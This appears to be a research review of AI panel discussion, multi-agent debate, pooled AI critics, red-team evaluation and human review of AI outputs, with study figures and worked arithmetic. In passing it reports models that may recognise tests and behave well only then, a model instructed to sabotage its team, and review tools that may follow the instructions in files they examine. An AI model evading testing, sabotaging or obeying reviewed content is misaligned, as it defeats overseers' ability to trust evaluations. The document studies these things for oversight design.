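For the AI panels, Carro and colleagues instructed some judges to start from a true belief about the topic and others from a false one, for example that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Each panel had three or seven judges, with one side outnumbering the other by one. The judges read a debate, gave their own verdicts and then discussed the question for three rounds. Some panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Others combined as many as five models, each with a different invented background.

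| Panel | Accuracy before discussion | Accuracy after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model, forced to agree | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Seven copies of one model, free to differ | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Seven mixed judges, free to differ | 58.3% | 64.3% |

The first row is based on panel verdicts, and the other two are based on the verdicts of individual members. The fall in the second row could be due to chance. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven did not significantly change final accuracy under any rule, including separate voting.

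The judges tended to conform to the majority. On panels of three copies, 25% of judges who were in the minority after the debate changed their answer during discussion, compared with 8% of those in the majority. When the panel had to agree, 54% of minority judges changed their answer. Forced consensus reduced accuracy most on panels where most judges had started from the true belief, from 93% to 82%.

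On the panels of three copies, 26% of correct minority judges gave up their answer, while only 18% of mistaken ones adopted the right answer. On mixed panels of seven, correct minority judges gave up their answer less often (11%) than mistaken ones adopted the right one (28%).

These results are good evidence that judges conform, but weak evidence about how accurate ordinary AI panels are. Accuracy was close to 50% largely because the researchers had told about half the judges to believe something false. Without such instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85% of the time before it read a debate. The mixed panels differed from the others in both their models and their invented backgrounds, so it is unclear which difference helped.

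It is also unclear whether the mixed panels needed to discuss their verdicts. If a panel's majority is right more often than its average member, members will become more accurate just by moving towards the majority. A vote would give the same benefit without discussion, but the researchers did not test voting on mixed panels.

### When AI models read each other's answers

In much of the research on AI discussion, "multi-agent debate" means that several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, and then a majority vote decides the result. The models have no assigned sides and there is usually no judge, so this is in effect a deliberating panel. In most of the experiments, the models answer questions rather than review somebody else's answers.

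*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared discussion with a vote on the models' first answers, using five copies of a small model and seven sets of questions, on subjects from arithmetic to which chatbot answer people prefer. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single copy averaged 72% accuracy, the vote 77% and the best form of discussion 74%. In most forms of discussion, accuracy fell as the number of rounds increased. With Llama 3.1 8B, the corresponding figures were 62%, 72% and 70%.

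Their explanation is a simple model of how an AI changes its mind. Each agent gives every possible answer a weight and chooses an answer with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave it:

new weight = old weight + number of agents that gave this answer

Suppose five agents each start with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of being right. During discussion, each agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent that gave it. If three of the five first answers are right, which is the average, the weights become 9 and 6, and the chance of a right answer is still 60%. If four are right, the chance rises to 67%, and if only two are right, it falls to 53%. Discussion can move the agents in either direction but doesn't improve them on average, a pattern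 mathematicians call a martingale. Voting on the first answers does better, because a majority of five independent agents is right 68% of the time.

The model's crucial assumption is that agents only count answers. A right answer with a good argument therefore has no more influence than a wrong one, which is the opposite of "truth wins". Choi and colleagues found that the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the model predicts. They also tried an idealised version in which any agent that found the right answer kept it. On formal logic, this raised accuracy after five rounds from 50% to 68%. The rule is unusable in practice because it requires knowing the right answer, but it shows how much accuracy the agents lost by abandoning right answers.

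*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) reports very different results on logic puzzles. Each character in a puzzle is a knight, who always tells the truth, a knave, who always lies, or a spy, who may do either. The solver has to work out who is who from what they say. Teams of AI models first proposed complete solutions, then discussed one character at a time and revised their answers. On puzzles with four characters, a vote on the first proposals solved 17%, while a vote after discussion solved 69%. With eight characters, the figures were 3% and 36%.

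Some of this gain may come from the extra work, because a model that rechecks a puzzle one character at a time might improve without seeing anyone else's answer. A stronger model could also break ties. Still, the models sometimes overturned a wrong majority, and these reversals contributed more to final accuracy than any other change of position. Weak models seldom did this. When most of the team was wrong, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the right answer 34% of the time and one of the Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite agents only 4% of the time. Showing the agents one another's confidence scores or adding a second round of discussion made no clear difference.

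### Do AI teams waste their experts?

Pappu and colleagues report that teams of four AI models fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of "their best member" on five sets of difficult questions. The best member here is whichever model happened to be right on each question, so the benchmark is the truth-wins ideal, which counts a question as solved if any of the four models solved it. The result is not a strong argument for using a single expert, because no one could choose that expert beforehand.

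The comparison with the model that was best overall is much kinder to the teams:

| Questions | Vote without discussion | Team after discussion | Best single model | At least one model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (academic subjects) | 83% | 86% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 73% | 76% | 78% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 44% | 51% | 52% | 62.3% |
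| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 14% | 28% | 29% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 61% | 63% | 73.5% | 79% |

The teams did slightly worse than the best single model on four of the sets and much worse on mathematics, but they beat a vote without discussion on all five. Each set had only 100 questions, so most of the differences are weak evidence on their own. The teams combined models of very unequal ability, which hurts a simple vote because several weak models can outvote a strong one. Choi and colleagues mostly used identical copies of a model, none of which has special expertise for a discussion to bring out.

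The clearest evidence of wasted expertise comes from a task in which teams of models ranked 15 items by usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon. One model in each team received NASA's expert reasoning. The team's ranking errors were 79% larger than the expert's, and 82% larger when the other models knew who the expert was. Models often proposed a compromise between the expert's ranking and their own. Teams did worse when they compromised more and better when they deferred to the expert. Larger teams also fell further behind the expert.

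This kind of compromise is easy in a ranking, since the team can always move an item halfway. The same could happen on a review panel that gives scores. If one reviewer gives a patch 1 out of 10 because it deletes files and the others give it 9, agreeing on 7 makes no sense. But compromise helped when the researchers told one model to sabotage the team. The others diluted its advice too, so it did little damage.

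### When exchange beats voting

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, set out two conditions for discussion to improve on a vote. At least one member must have the right answer when the majority is wrong, and the panel must then be able to recognise that answer. They express the gain over a vote as

gain = H × R + N × I − V × L

- H is the share of questions on which somebody is right but the majority is wrong, and R is the fraction of these that discussion puts right.
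- N is the share on which nobody starts with the right answer, and I is the fraction of these that discussion solves.
- V is the share on which the majority is already right, and L is the fraction of these that discussion spoils.

Suppose a panel faces 100 questions. Before discussion, the majority is right on 70, a minority is right on 12 and nobody is right on 18. If discussion corrects the verdict on six of the 12 and one of the 18 but makes it wrong on three of the 70, the panel gets four more questions right than it would by voting. If discussion corrects only three of the 12 and none of the 18, and makes the verdict wrong on four of the 70, the panel gets one fewer right than it would by voting.

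To meet the first condition, Zhao and colleagues made many slightly altered versions of one model and picked four that tended to solve different questions. In one test with Qwen3-4B, the majority was right on 72.3% of questions at the start, and at least one agent was right on 84.0%. After five rounds of discussion, both figures were 76.3%, so there were no longer any questions that only a minority got right.

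The second condition depends on whether models respond to their peers' reasons or only to how many peers give each answer. The researchers tested this by keeping the question and the candidate answers fixed while varying the peer explanations a model read. They used correct and incorrect explanations of equal length, with every mention of the answer removed. The correct explanations moved the models further towards the right answer than the incorrect ones did. This is evidence against the assumption that agents only count answers, at least for these models.

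Discussion improved average accuracy modestly. Across eight sets of questions, Qwen3-4B averaged 71.6% with a vote of 20 separate answers, 74.8% with ordinary discussion and 76.2% when a label-free method chose the four agents for the discussion. Most of the advantage came from 60 questions about morality, where the scores were 30%, 50% and 63%. Without them, the averages are 77.5%, 78.3% and 78.1%. With OLMo-3-7B, discussion also improved the overall average but lowered accuracy on the MATH500 mathematics problems from 88.3% to between 84.0% and 85.3%. Some OLMo agents had right answers that the majority had missed, but discussion changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

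### Does the structure of the task decide it?

If demonstrability were all that mattered, discussion should help most on mathematics and logic. The results for AI panels do not follow this order:

| Task | Panel | Vote without discussion | After discussion | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Five copies of Qwen2.5-7B | 99% | 76% | Choi and colleagues |
| Logic puzzles with four characters | Teams of AI models | 17% | 69% | Wu and colleagues |
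| Medical exam questions | Five copies of Qwen2.5-7B | 79% | 81% | Choi and colleagues |
| Little-known facts about science | Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, forced to agree | 49% | 44% | Carro and colleagues |

Discussion did harm on arithmetic but helped a great deal on logic puzzles, even though anyone competent can check the answers to both. The accuracy of the initial vote probably explains much of the difference. On arithmetic, a single copy was right 81% of the time, and the copies made different slips, so the vote was almost perfect and discussion could do little except make it worse. On the logic puzzles, the vote was nearly always wrong, so discussion had few correct verdicts to overturn. The puzzles also break down into separate statements that a team can check one at a time.

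The results of discussion also depend on its design and on the model. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 141 studies in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* and found that designing a discussion involves about a dozen decisions. They conclude that comparisons between studies are unreliable when researchers don't state these decisions. Zhao and colleagues saw no gain from discussion with the older Qwen2.5-3B but a lasting gain with Qwen3-4B, so some of the failures with small older models may not apply to current ones.

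When a panel reviews a code patch, discussion is most useful if a reviewer has found a fault to show the others. If nobody has, the panel may as well vote. When a panel grades the severity of a clinical omission, one doctor may know a fact that the others lack, such as how often local doctors prescribe the missing drug. Members could share such facts in writing and then grade the omission separately, which would give them the information without the pressure to agree.

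None of these experiments tested discussion of open-ended advice. The morality questions that Zhao and colleagues used had official answers, but a user's own dilemma has none. Without one, nobody can tell whether a panel member who changes sides has learned something or given in. An organiser who wants to know how opinion is divided should therefore collect separate verdicts before the discussion and keep them, even if the panel later agrees.

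## When do several critics or red teamers find more faults than one?

When an organiser pools critics' findings instead of counting votes, only one critic needs to see a fault, provided that someone can confirm it. If the critics notice faults independently, the chance that the group finds a given fault follows the truth-wins formula.

Pooling also keeps every false alarm on the list until someone checks it, so extra critics help most when their reports are easy to confirm. If several critics object that a chatbot's advice is too harsh, pooling their reports only gives the organiser more opinions.

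OpenAI's CriticGPT, a model trained to find bugs in code, was an early example of both effects. McAleese and colleagues introduced it in a 2024 paper. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) summarises that paper as finding that such critics caught more bugs in AI-written code than unaided people did, but also reported some that did not exist.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI-written program has 20 faults. Five of them are invisible to every critic, perhaps because they break a requirement that nobody gave the critics. Each critic independently finds 40% of the other 15 and adds two false alarms that no other critic raises. On average, the results are:

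| Critics | Real faults found | Share of all faults | False alarms | Duplicate reports | New faults from the last critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 30% | 2 | 0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 9.6 | 48% | 4 | 2 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 11.8 | 59% | 6 | 6 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 13.8 | 69% | 10 | 16 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 14.9 | 75% | 20 | 45 | 0.06 |

Recall, the share of real faults that the critics find, cannot exceed 75% here, however many critics there are. Each new critic finds fewer new faults than the one before but still raises two false alarms. The fifth critic raises about 2.6 false alarms for every new fault, and the tenth raises 33. If dismissing a false alarm takes ten minutes, false alarms take up about 26 minutes for each new fault the fifth critic finds and five and a half hours for each one the tenth finds.

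The burden of checking false alarms also depends on how many faults there are. If the program had only four faults, one of which no critic could detect, five critics would find about three and still raise ten false alarms. So as AI work improves, people will have to check more false alarms for each fault found, unless critics also raise fewer of them.

### Reading the same code again

Dong measured these effects on short Python functions written by Claude Haiku 4.5. Of the functions that passed the tests the model could see, 110 failed a set of hidden tests and 910 passed. AI auditors read all 110 faulty functions and a sample of 150 correct ones, without seeing the hidden tests. A function counted as flagged if an auditor recommended blocking it in at least one reading.

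| Readings pooled | Faulty functions flagged | Correct functions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One, by GPT-5.6-terra | 10.7% | about 4.5% |
| Eight, by GPT-5.6-terra | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| Twenty, by three models | 48.2% | 36.0% |

If the eight readings had been independent, they would have flagged about 60% of the faulty functions, twice as many as they did. The auditor found some faults easily and almost never found others. After forty readings by six models, 32 of the 110 faulty functions were still unflagged. Two AI raters judged that the specification did not settle what the function should do in 25 of these. The hidden tests had a definite answer in those cases, but a critic with only the specification could not have shown that it was correct.

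At these rates, most flagged functions would be correct. On the full set of 1,020 functions, one reading would flag about 12 faulty functions and 41 correct ones. Eight readings would flag about 33 and 146, an increase of 21 faulty functions and about 105 correct ones. With all twenty readings, only one flagged function in seven would be faulty. Some of the flags on functions counted as correct may be justified, since a function can pass the hidden tests and still be faulty.

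Better instructions can help as much as more readings. Dong added one sentence asking the auditor to look for what the visible tests did not cover. With that sentence, a single reading flagged 25 of a smaller set of 56 faulty functions, up from 10. The share of correct functions flagged also rose by 12.5 percentage points, though that increase could be due to chance.

Critics that work by different methods may complement each other better than repeated readings do. Dong also tested reports of scientific results with an ordinary program that checked whether each number matched its source, and with an AI auditor. The program caught all 49 reports that contradicted their sources. It caught none of the 25 in which the same wrong number appeared everywhere, but the auditor flagged 23 of those, usually by working out the result from the code. The auditor also flagged 12 of 74 reports that Dong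 had intended to be sound, and eight of those flags were correct because the reports contained unintended defects.

### Review agents on real projects

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI agents that can explore a whole project as they review it. Their benchmark, CRBugBench, has 1,000 proposed changes to 98 open-source projects, each containing one bug that people later confirmed. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, named the bug among its top five findings in 71.9% of cases, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. On two large private projects at one company, performance fell by up to 25.5%, partly because more of the bugs there required knowledge of the rest of the project.

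The best agent found 71.9% of the bugs, and adding the human reviewers' findings raised the total to 82.1%, though nobody tested people and agents working together. People score 50% because of how the set of bugs was chosen: reviewers had caught half of them before the change went in and missed the other half. The agent found 64.2% of the bugs that people had missed, which, added to the half they had caught, gives 82.1%. The 64.2% is the more useful figure, because the 50% starting point would be different in a project with more careful reviewers.

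The researchers also merged several separate AI reviews into one list. The table shows the results for GPT-5.6-sol, averaged over the two halves of the benchmark:

| Arrangement | Bugs among the top five findings | Cost compared with one review |
|---|---|---|
| One review | 57% | 1.0 |
| Three reviews by the same model | 61% | 3.6 |
| Three reviews by different models | 60% | 3.5 |
| Five reviews by the same model | 62% | 5.5 |
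| One review with a request for more findings | 63% | 0.9 |

Asking one critic for a fuller list worked as well as pooling the reviews of five critics, at about a sixth of the cost. The default instructions told the critic to report only important findings, so it was probably leaving some out. Asking for more made almost no difference to Claude Opus 5, which already reported more. The table may understate the benefit of pooling, because an AI agent merged the reviews and could have dropped a real bug. The benchmark also doesn't count false alarms, since a finding that matches no known bug may still be right.

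Pooling added more in a test of security reviews. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 265 real code changes that had introduced a vulnerability. The best model found 78.1% of the vulnerabilities, and all eight together found 91%, or about 35 more. The eight together still missed 23. The top four models each found about three quarters, so those four alone would have missed only about one vulnerability if their misses had been independent.

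In 68% of the misses, the agent reported a problem in the right file but gave the wrong explanation. So whoever merges the reports can't assume that two critics who point to the same file have found the same fault. A developer who trusts the wrong explanation may fix something harmless and leave the vulnerability in place.

### Finding a fault and letting it pass

A reviewer who also gives the verdict may notice a fault and accept the work anyway. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 patches for the web framework Django, each model at three levels of effort. The researchers labelled 55 of the patches wrong, relying mainly on a strengthened set of tests. Every combination of model and effort accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches.

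The nine combinations produced 495 reviews of wrong patches, of which 290 accepted the patch. In 257 reviews, the reviewer named the defect that made the patch wrong, but 111 of these reviews still accepted the patch. If the models had served only as critics, all 257 reports would have reached whoever made the decision.

Some of the acceptances may have been reasonable. An AI coder judged that for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request did not require what the failing test checked. If so, a reviewer could describe the behaviour correctly and be right that it didn't matter. AI models also decided which reviews had named the defect, and no person checked their decisions.

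### Estimating what everyone missed

Two critics who work separately provide a rough estimate of the faults that neither found. Suppose one finds 12 real faults, the other finds 10, and eight are on both lists, which makes 14 different faults. The second critic found eight of the first critic's 12, or two thirds. If the second critic finds two thirds of all faults, then 10 is two thirds of the total, and the total is 15. As a formula:

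estimated total = (faults found by A × faults found by B) / faults found by both

Here the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15 faults, so the critics have probably missed about one. Biologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in the next.

The formula assumes that a fault the first critic finds is no easier than average for the second to find. If both critics find the easy faults and miss the hard ones, their lists overlap heavily and the formula underestimates the total. Suppose a program has ten easy faults, which each critic has a 90% chance of finding, and ten hard ones, which each has a 10% chance of finding. On average, each critic finds ten faults and about eight of them are on both lists, so the formula estimates a total of about 12 faults instead of 20.

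The estimate leaves out faults that no critic can see. In the worked example with 20 faults, two critics would on average find six each and have 2.4 in common, which gives an estimate of 15, the number of visible faults. The estimate can also be too high when critics look for different things. A security specialist and an accessibility specialist may share hardly any findings even if together they have found nearly every fault.

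Some experiments on AI critics can be used to check the formula, because the researchers knew the total number of faults. In the experiment in the last row below, Dong planted faults in 140 data tables, and an AI auditor and a program based on the tables' documentation both looked for them.

| Two checkers | Found by each | Found by both | Estimated total | Known total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and Claude Opus 5 on CRBugBench | 500 and 719 | 398 | 903 | 1,000 |
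| Claude Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on Shen and colleagues' patches | 29 and 27 | 22 | 36 | 55 |
| A program and an AI auditor on data tables | 92 and 65 | 45 | 133 | 140 |

The estimate is too low in all three cases, and it is furthest off for the two models from the same family. Their findings overlapped so much that an organiser would conclude they had missed only about two wrong patches, when they had missed 21. Part of this gap may come from the disputed labels. In the other two cases the checkers were of different kinds, and the estimates were within about 10% of the true figure. But three comparisons are too few for a rule, and CRBugBench leaves out any bug that nobody ever found. An organiser should treat the estimate as a minimum when the critics are similar, and remove false alarms before calculating it.

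### Reviews of instructions for AI agents

Critics did much worse on documents that no test can check. Many software projects contain instruction files, which tell AI coding agents how to work on the project. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) collected 1,912 concerns people had raised about changes to such files, and asked three AI tools to review the same changes. OpenCode raised 3.9% of those concerns, Claude Code 3.2% and Codex 1.3%. Together the tools raised 6.9%.

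It would be wrong to set this figure beside the 71.9% on CRBugBench and conclude that critics are ten times better at code. The two scores measure different things:

- CRBugBench asks whether an agent found one known bug. The instruction-file benchmark asks how many of about four human concerns per change a tool raised, and counts a match only if a judge can quote the passage that makes the same point.
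- Every CRBugBench task contains a concrete defect that people confirmed. Many of the human concerns were matters of judgment, such as whether a rule was worth having.
- The AI models were different, and Codex wrote fewer than 600 characters in about a third of its reviews.
- Nobody measured how many of one person's concerns a second person would have raised.

Yang and colleagues cite a closer comparison, a benchmark of human comments on code, where single tools recovered 20% to 32% of the comments and four together recovered 41.5%. This suggests that instruction files are harder for AI critics to review than code, though the size of the difference is uncertain.

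Structure explains only part of the difficulty, because the tools missed most of the checkable errors too. They raised up to about 7% of the concerns about outdated or false statements, and at most 2.2% of those about whether a rule belonged in the file. The researchers suggest that a tool may also load the file under review as its own instructions and start following the rules it is supposed to evaluate.

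The concerns the tools raised also overlapped little. All three raised the same concern in only three cases, and together they covered nearly twice as many concerns as the best tool alone. Pooling can therefore bring a large relative gain while recall remains very low, so an organiser who looked only at the gain would be misled.

### Reviews of scientific papers

Scientific papers have parts that can be checked, such as calculations, and parts that call for judgment, such as claims that a result matters. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' reviewers and from three AI agents, which could read the manuscripts, data and code. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and supported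 by enough evidence.

| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Criticisms that met all three standards |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human reviewer of each paper | 92% | 48% |
| Lowest-rated human reviewer of each paper | 79% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human reviewer but fewer trivial points. They probably made fewer trivial points partly because they were told to make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers had no limit and averaged about nine. A person limited to five would presumably leave out minor points too.

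The benefit of pooling reviewers depends on what each new one adds. One AI reviewer raised about 27% of the points that a given human reviewer had made, and another human raised 26%. Three AI reviewers together raised 46%, less than the 61% or so expected if they had been independent. No human reviewer had made roughly a quarter of the AI criticisms, and 82% of those were correct, so people and AI reviewers each found things that the other missed.

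The researchers compared pairs of criticisms of the same paper, each pair drawn from two reviewers. The criticisms made the same point 21% of the time when both reviewers were AIs and 3% of the time when both were human. This sevenfold difference partly reflects the length of the reviews, because the same degree of overlap gives a higher match rate when lists are shorter. Two identical lists of four criticisms match on four of 16 possible pairs, or 25%, while two identical lists of nine match on nine of 81, or 11%. Allowing for this, the AI reviewers overlapped perhaps three times as much as the human reviewers. A journal would lose little variety by replacing one of its three reviewers with an AI, but a lot by replacing all three.

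Three AI reviews contain about 12 criticisms, of which roughly two are wrong. That list is short enough to check, but the criticisms are not always easy to confirm. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed 86% of the time on whether it was correct and 60% of the time on how significant it was. Kappa was only about 0.3 for both judgments, though the high share of correct criticisms lowers the kappa for correctness.

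### Who looks, and what counts as success

Red teaming means trying to make a model misbehave, to find its weaknesses before others do. Red teamers resemble critics because one reproducible failure is enough to show a weakness, however many other attempts found nothing. What a team finds depends on what its members think of trying. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or use test sets for this work. The interviewees' professional backgrounds influenced whether they treated red teaming as open exploration or as sorting outputs into categories of harm. The interviews don't measure how many more faults a varied team would find.

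A whole team can miss the same fault, as the paper's review of earlier research shows. Most test sets come from institutions in wealthy countries and use English. Hofmann and colleagues found that language models gave speakers of African American English lower-prestige jobs and harsher criminal judgments than speakers of standard American English. A team that writes every test in standard English can't discover this, however large it is, but a member who thinks to vary the dialect can.

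Red teamers also have to decide what counts as a failure. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that lead to a harmful response. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition or relied on an automated evaluator to identify harm.

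The researchers then applied eight evaluators to the same 1,040 responses from two older models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, and one of them labelled the responses by hand. The measured success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Two of the evaluators even ranked the models in opposite orders:

| Evaluator | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human rater | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
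| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The evaluators disagreed partly about what counts as harm. When Llama 3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates, some flagged it for violence and others treated it as parody. Other disagreements came from plain errors, as when OpenAI Moderation flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. The success rate also depended on the cutoff score. For one evaluator that scored responses from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 or more counted as successes and 1.3% when only 5s did.

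An organiser can't add up the successes of two red teams unless both define success the same way. All eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, but the 112 on which they disagreed included 39 of the 48 that the human rater considered harmful. Those labels came from one person and are only one reasonable standard.

### What finding nothing proves

If a model fails on a share *p* of inputs, the chance that *n* independent tests reveal no failure is (1 − p)^n. To be reasonably sure that failures are rarer than a given rate, a tester needs enough clean tests to bring this chance below 5%:

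| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 |

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. A model that fails once in 1,000 requests has a 59% chance of passing all 520, and a model that fails half as often has a 77% chance. A clean result therefore favours the safer model by only 1.3 to 1. With failure rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, it favours the safer model by about 14 to 1. Kaur calculates that a clean result on 520 requests is stronger evidence than a single failure only when the worse model fails more often than about once in 750 requests.

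Dividing the 520 requests among five red teamers would not change these odds, but using methods that succeed much more often against dangerous models than safe ones would. If a method succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, a failed attempt is 9 times as likely if the model is safe as if it is dangerous. If the method succeeds against 85% of safe models instead, a failed attempt is only 1.5 times as likely. A high attack success rate therefore does not show that a red team's failure to find faults is strong evidence of safety.

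The arithmetic also holds only if the tests resemble real use and their results are independent. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models distinguish tests from real-world use more often than before, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, every red teamer whose tests it recognises will find nothing, and 300,000 clean results could all be due to the model recognising the tests.

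## When is one reviewer enough, and when should a case be passed on?

A single reviewer's approval is useful only if that reviewer would probably have noticed a fault. Even competent reviewers may miss faults because of automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and overlook signs that it isn't. Confirmation bias is the broader tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Reviewers also gain little from careful checking if the AI is nearly always right. An organiser can add a second reviewer to every case or use escalation, passing on only the cases that meet a set condition.

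### Reviewers who already know the AI's answer

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested how well laypeople check an AI's answers when they know that it is usually right. They gave 106 freelancers 48 difficult questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and participants went through four steps:

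1. They stated how likely each answer was.
2. They read an answer by GPT-4, a 2023 model, knowing that it was right most of the time but not always.
3. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI.
4. They stated their final probabilities.

Half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. They were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so accepting its answer every time would have worked just as well as doing the research.

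People became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Some rise in confidence can be reasonable. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and research exposes half of all wrong answers without casting doubt on right ones. An answer that is not exposed then has an 86% chance of being right. But confidence in the exposed answers should drop to zero, so average confidence in wrong answers should fall from 75% to 43%, whereas in the experiment it rose.

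The participants did move less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong, so they were not accepting everything it said. The questions may also have been too hard to research in 20 minutes. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer before starting, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much better they would have done without it. Experts later judged that, on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, only 39% of its research suggestions would probably lead a layperson towards the right answer. A rubric written by the system under review could likewise direct reviewers away from that system's mistakes.

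In a preliminary experiment, 192 people each answered four such questions with help from an AI model that was right 75% of the time on its own. Those who only chatted with it were right 69% of the time. Those who also saw its arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, which is not clearly different from the model's own score. According to the longer version of the paper (2025), seeing both arguments improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong.

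Bowman and colleagues found in 2022 that people working with a model did better than either the model or people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that people who answered a factual question correctly had sent the model fewer messages (4.5 on average) than people who answered wrongly (5.6). They suggest that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. Harder questions probably also led to longer conversations, so the pattern is only weak evidence for this explanation. But if this explanation is right, the advantage over the model alone will shrink as models become able to answer every question their reviewers can.

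Reviewers can also trust an AI too little. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* describes an experiment with hundreds of radiologists. An AI tool alone outperformed roughly three quarters of them, but those who had the tool did about as well on average as those who did not. The radiologists gave the tool's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgment, and treated the two as separate evidence even though both often relied on the same information.

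### Paying for attention when faults are rare

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are faulty. A reviewer who approves everything without reading is right 95% of the time. If the AI improves and only 10 outputs are faulty, the same reviewer is right 99% of the time.

Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research on this problem by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. As AI errors become rarer, motivating careful review costs more because a reviewer's effort seldom makes a difference. An organisation may then accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable AI that keeps reviewers alert.

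Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, generalise this result. In their model, the AI makes an error with probability *p*, and a reviewer who puts in effort *e* corrects it with probability q(e). The final output is right with probability

1 − p(1 − q(e))

For a simple example, suppose that q(e) equals *e*, that effort costs the reviewer e²/2, and that the reviewer earns a reward *R* for each output that ends up right. The reviewer's expected gain is R(1 − p(1 − e)) − e²/2, which is highest when e = pR. For the reviewer to catch 70% of errors, *R* must therefore equal 0.7/p:

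| AI error rate | Reward per correct output |
|---|---|
| 5% | 14 |
| 1% | 70 |
| 0.1% | 700 |

The units are arbitrary, but on the same scale the effort of a fully careful review is only 0.5. Nearly all the money is spent on outputs that were right anyway. Yin and colleagues prove that under any scheme that rewards only accurate results, the payment needed to keep reviewers working grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. Such schemes include random spot checks and rewards for agreeing with other reviewers.

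Their solution is to plant known errors in a small share of outputs and pay a bonus for each one the reviewer corrects. If 5% of the outputs contain a planted error and the bonus is 14, the reviewer in the example will again catch 70% of errors, however rarely the AI fails. The expected bonus is only 0.49 per output. Planted errors also let the organiser measure what share of errors a reviewer catches, which is hard to learn from real work when nobody knows how many errors it contains.

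Planting errors works only if reviewers cannot tell them from real ones. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing mistakes the AI made in the past. Before anyone uses the outputs, someone also has to remove any planted errors the reviewer missed. It is easy to plant a bug in a patch or delete a fact from a clinical note. It is much harder to plant an error of judgment in moral advice, because competent reviewers may disagree about whether it is an error.

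The proof assumes that reviewers know the error rate and care only about pay and effort, so professional pride could make the problem less severe. It also does not cover bonuses for each real fault found, which an organiser could pay where faults are easy to confirm. But when faults are rare, the bonus would have to be large, which would tempt reviewers to report doubtful faults.

### What a second reviewer adds

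Suppose the first reviewer catches 35 of the 50 faulty outputs, or 70%, and misses 15. A second, independent reviewer who also catches 70% of faults finds 10.5 of those 15 on average, which brings the total to 45.5. But the faults that remain are often the hardest to see, and the second reviewer may have the same training and blind spots as the first. If the second reviewer catches only 30% of what the first one missed, the total is 39.5.

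The second reviewer has to read the 965 outputs that the first did not reject, assuming that the first raised no false alarms:

| Arrangement | Faults caught | Faults missed | Second readings per extra fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 35 | 15 | – |
| Independent second reviewer | 45.5 | 4.5 | 92 |
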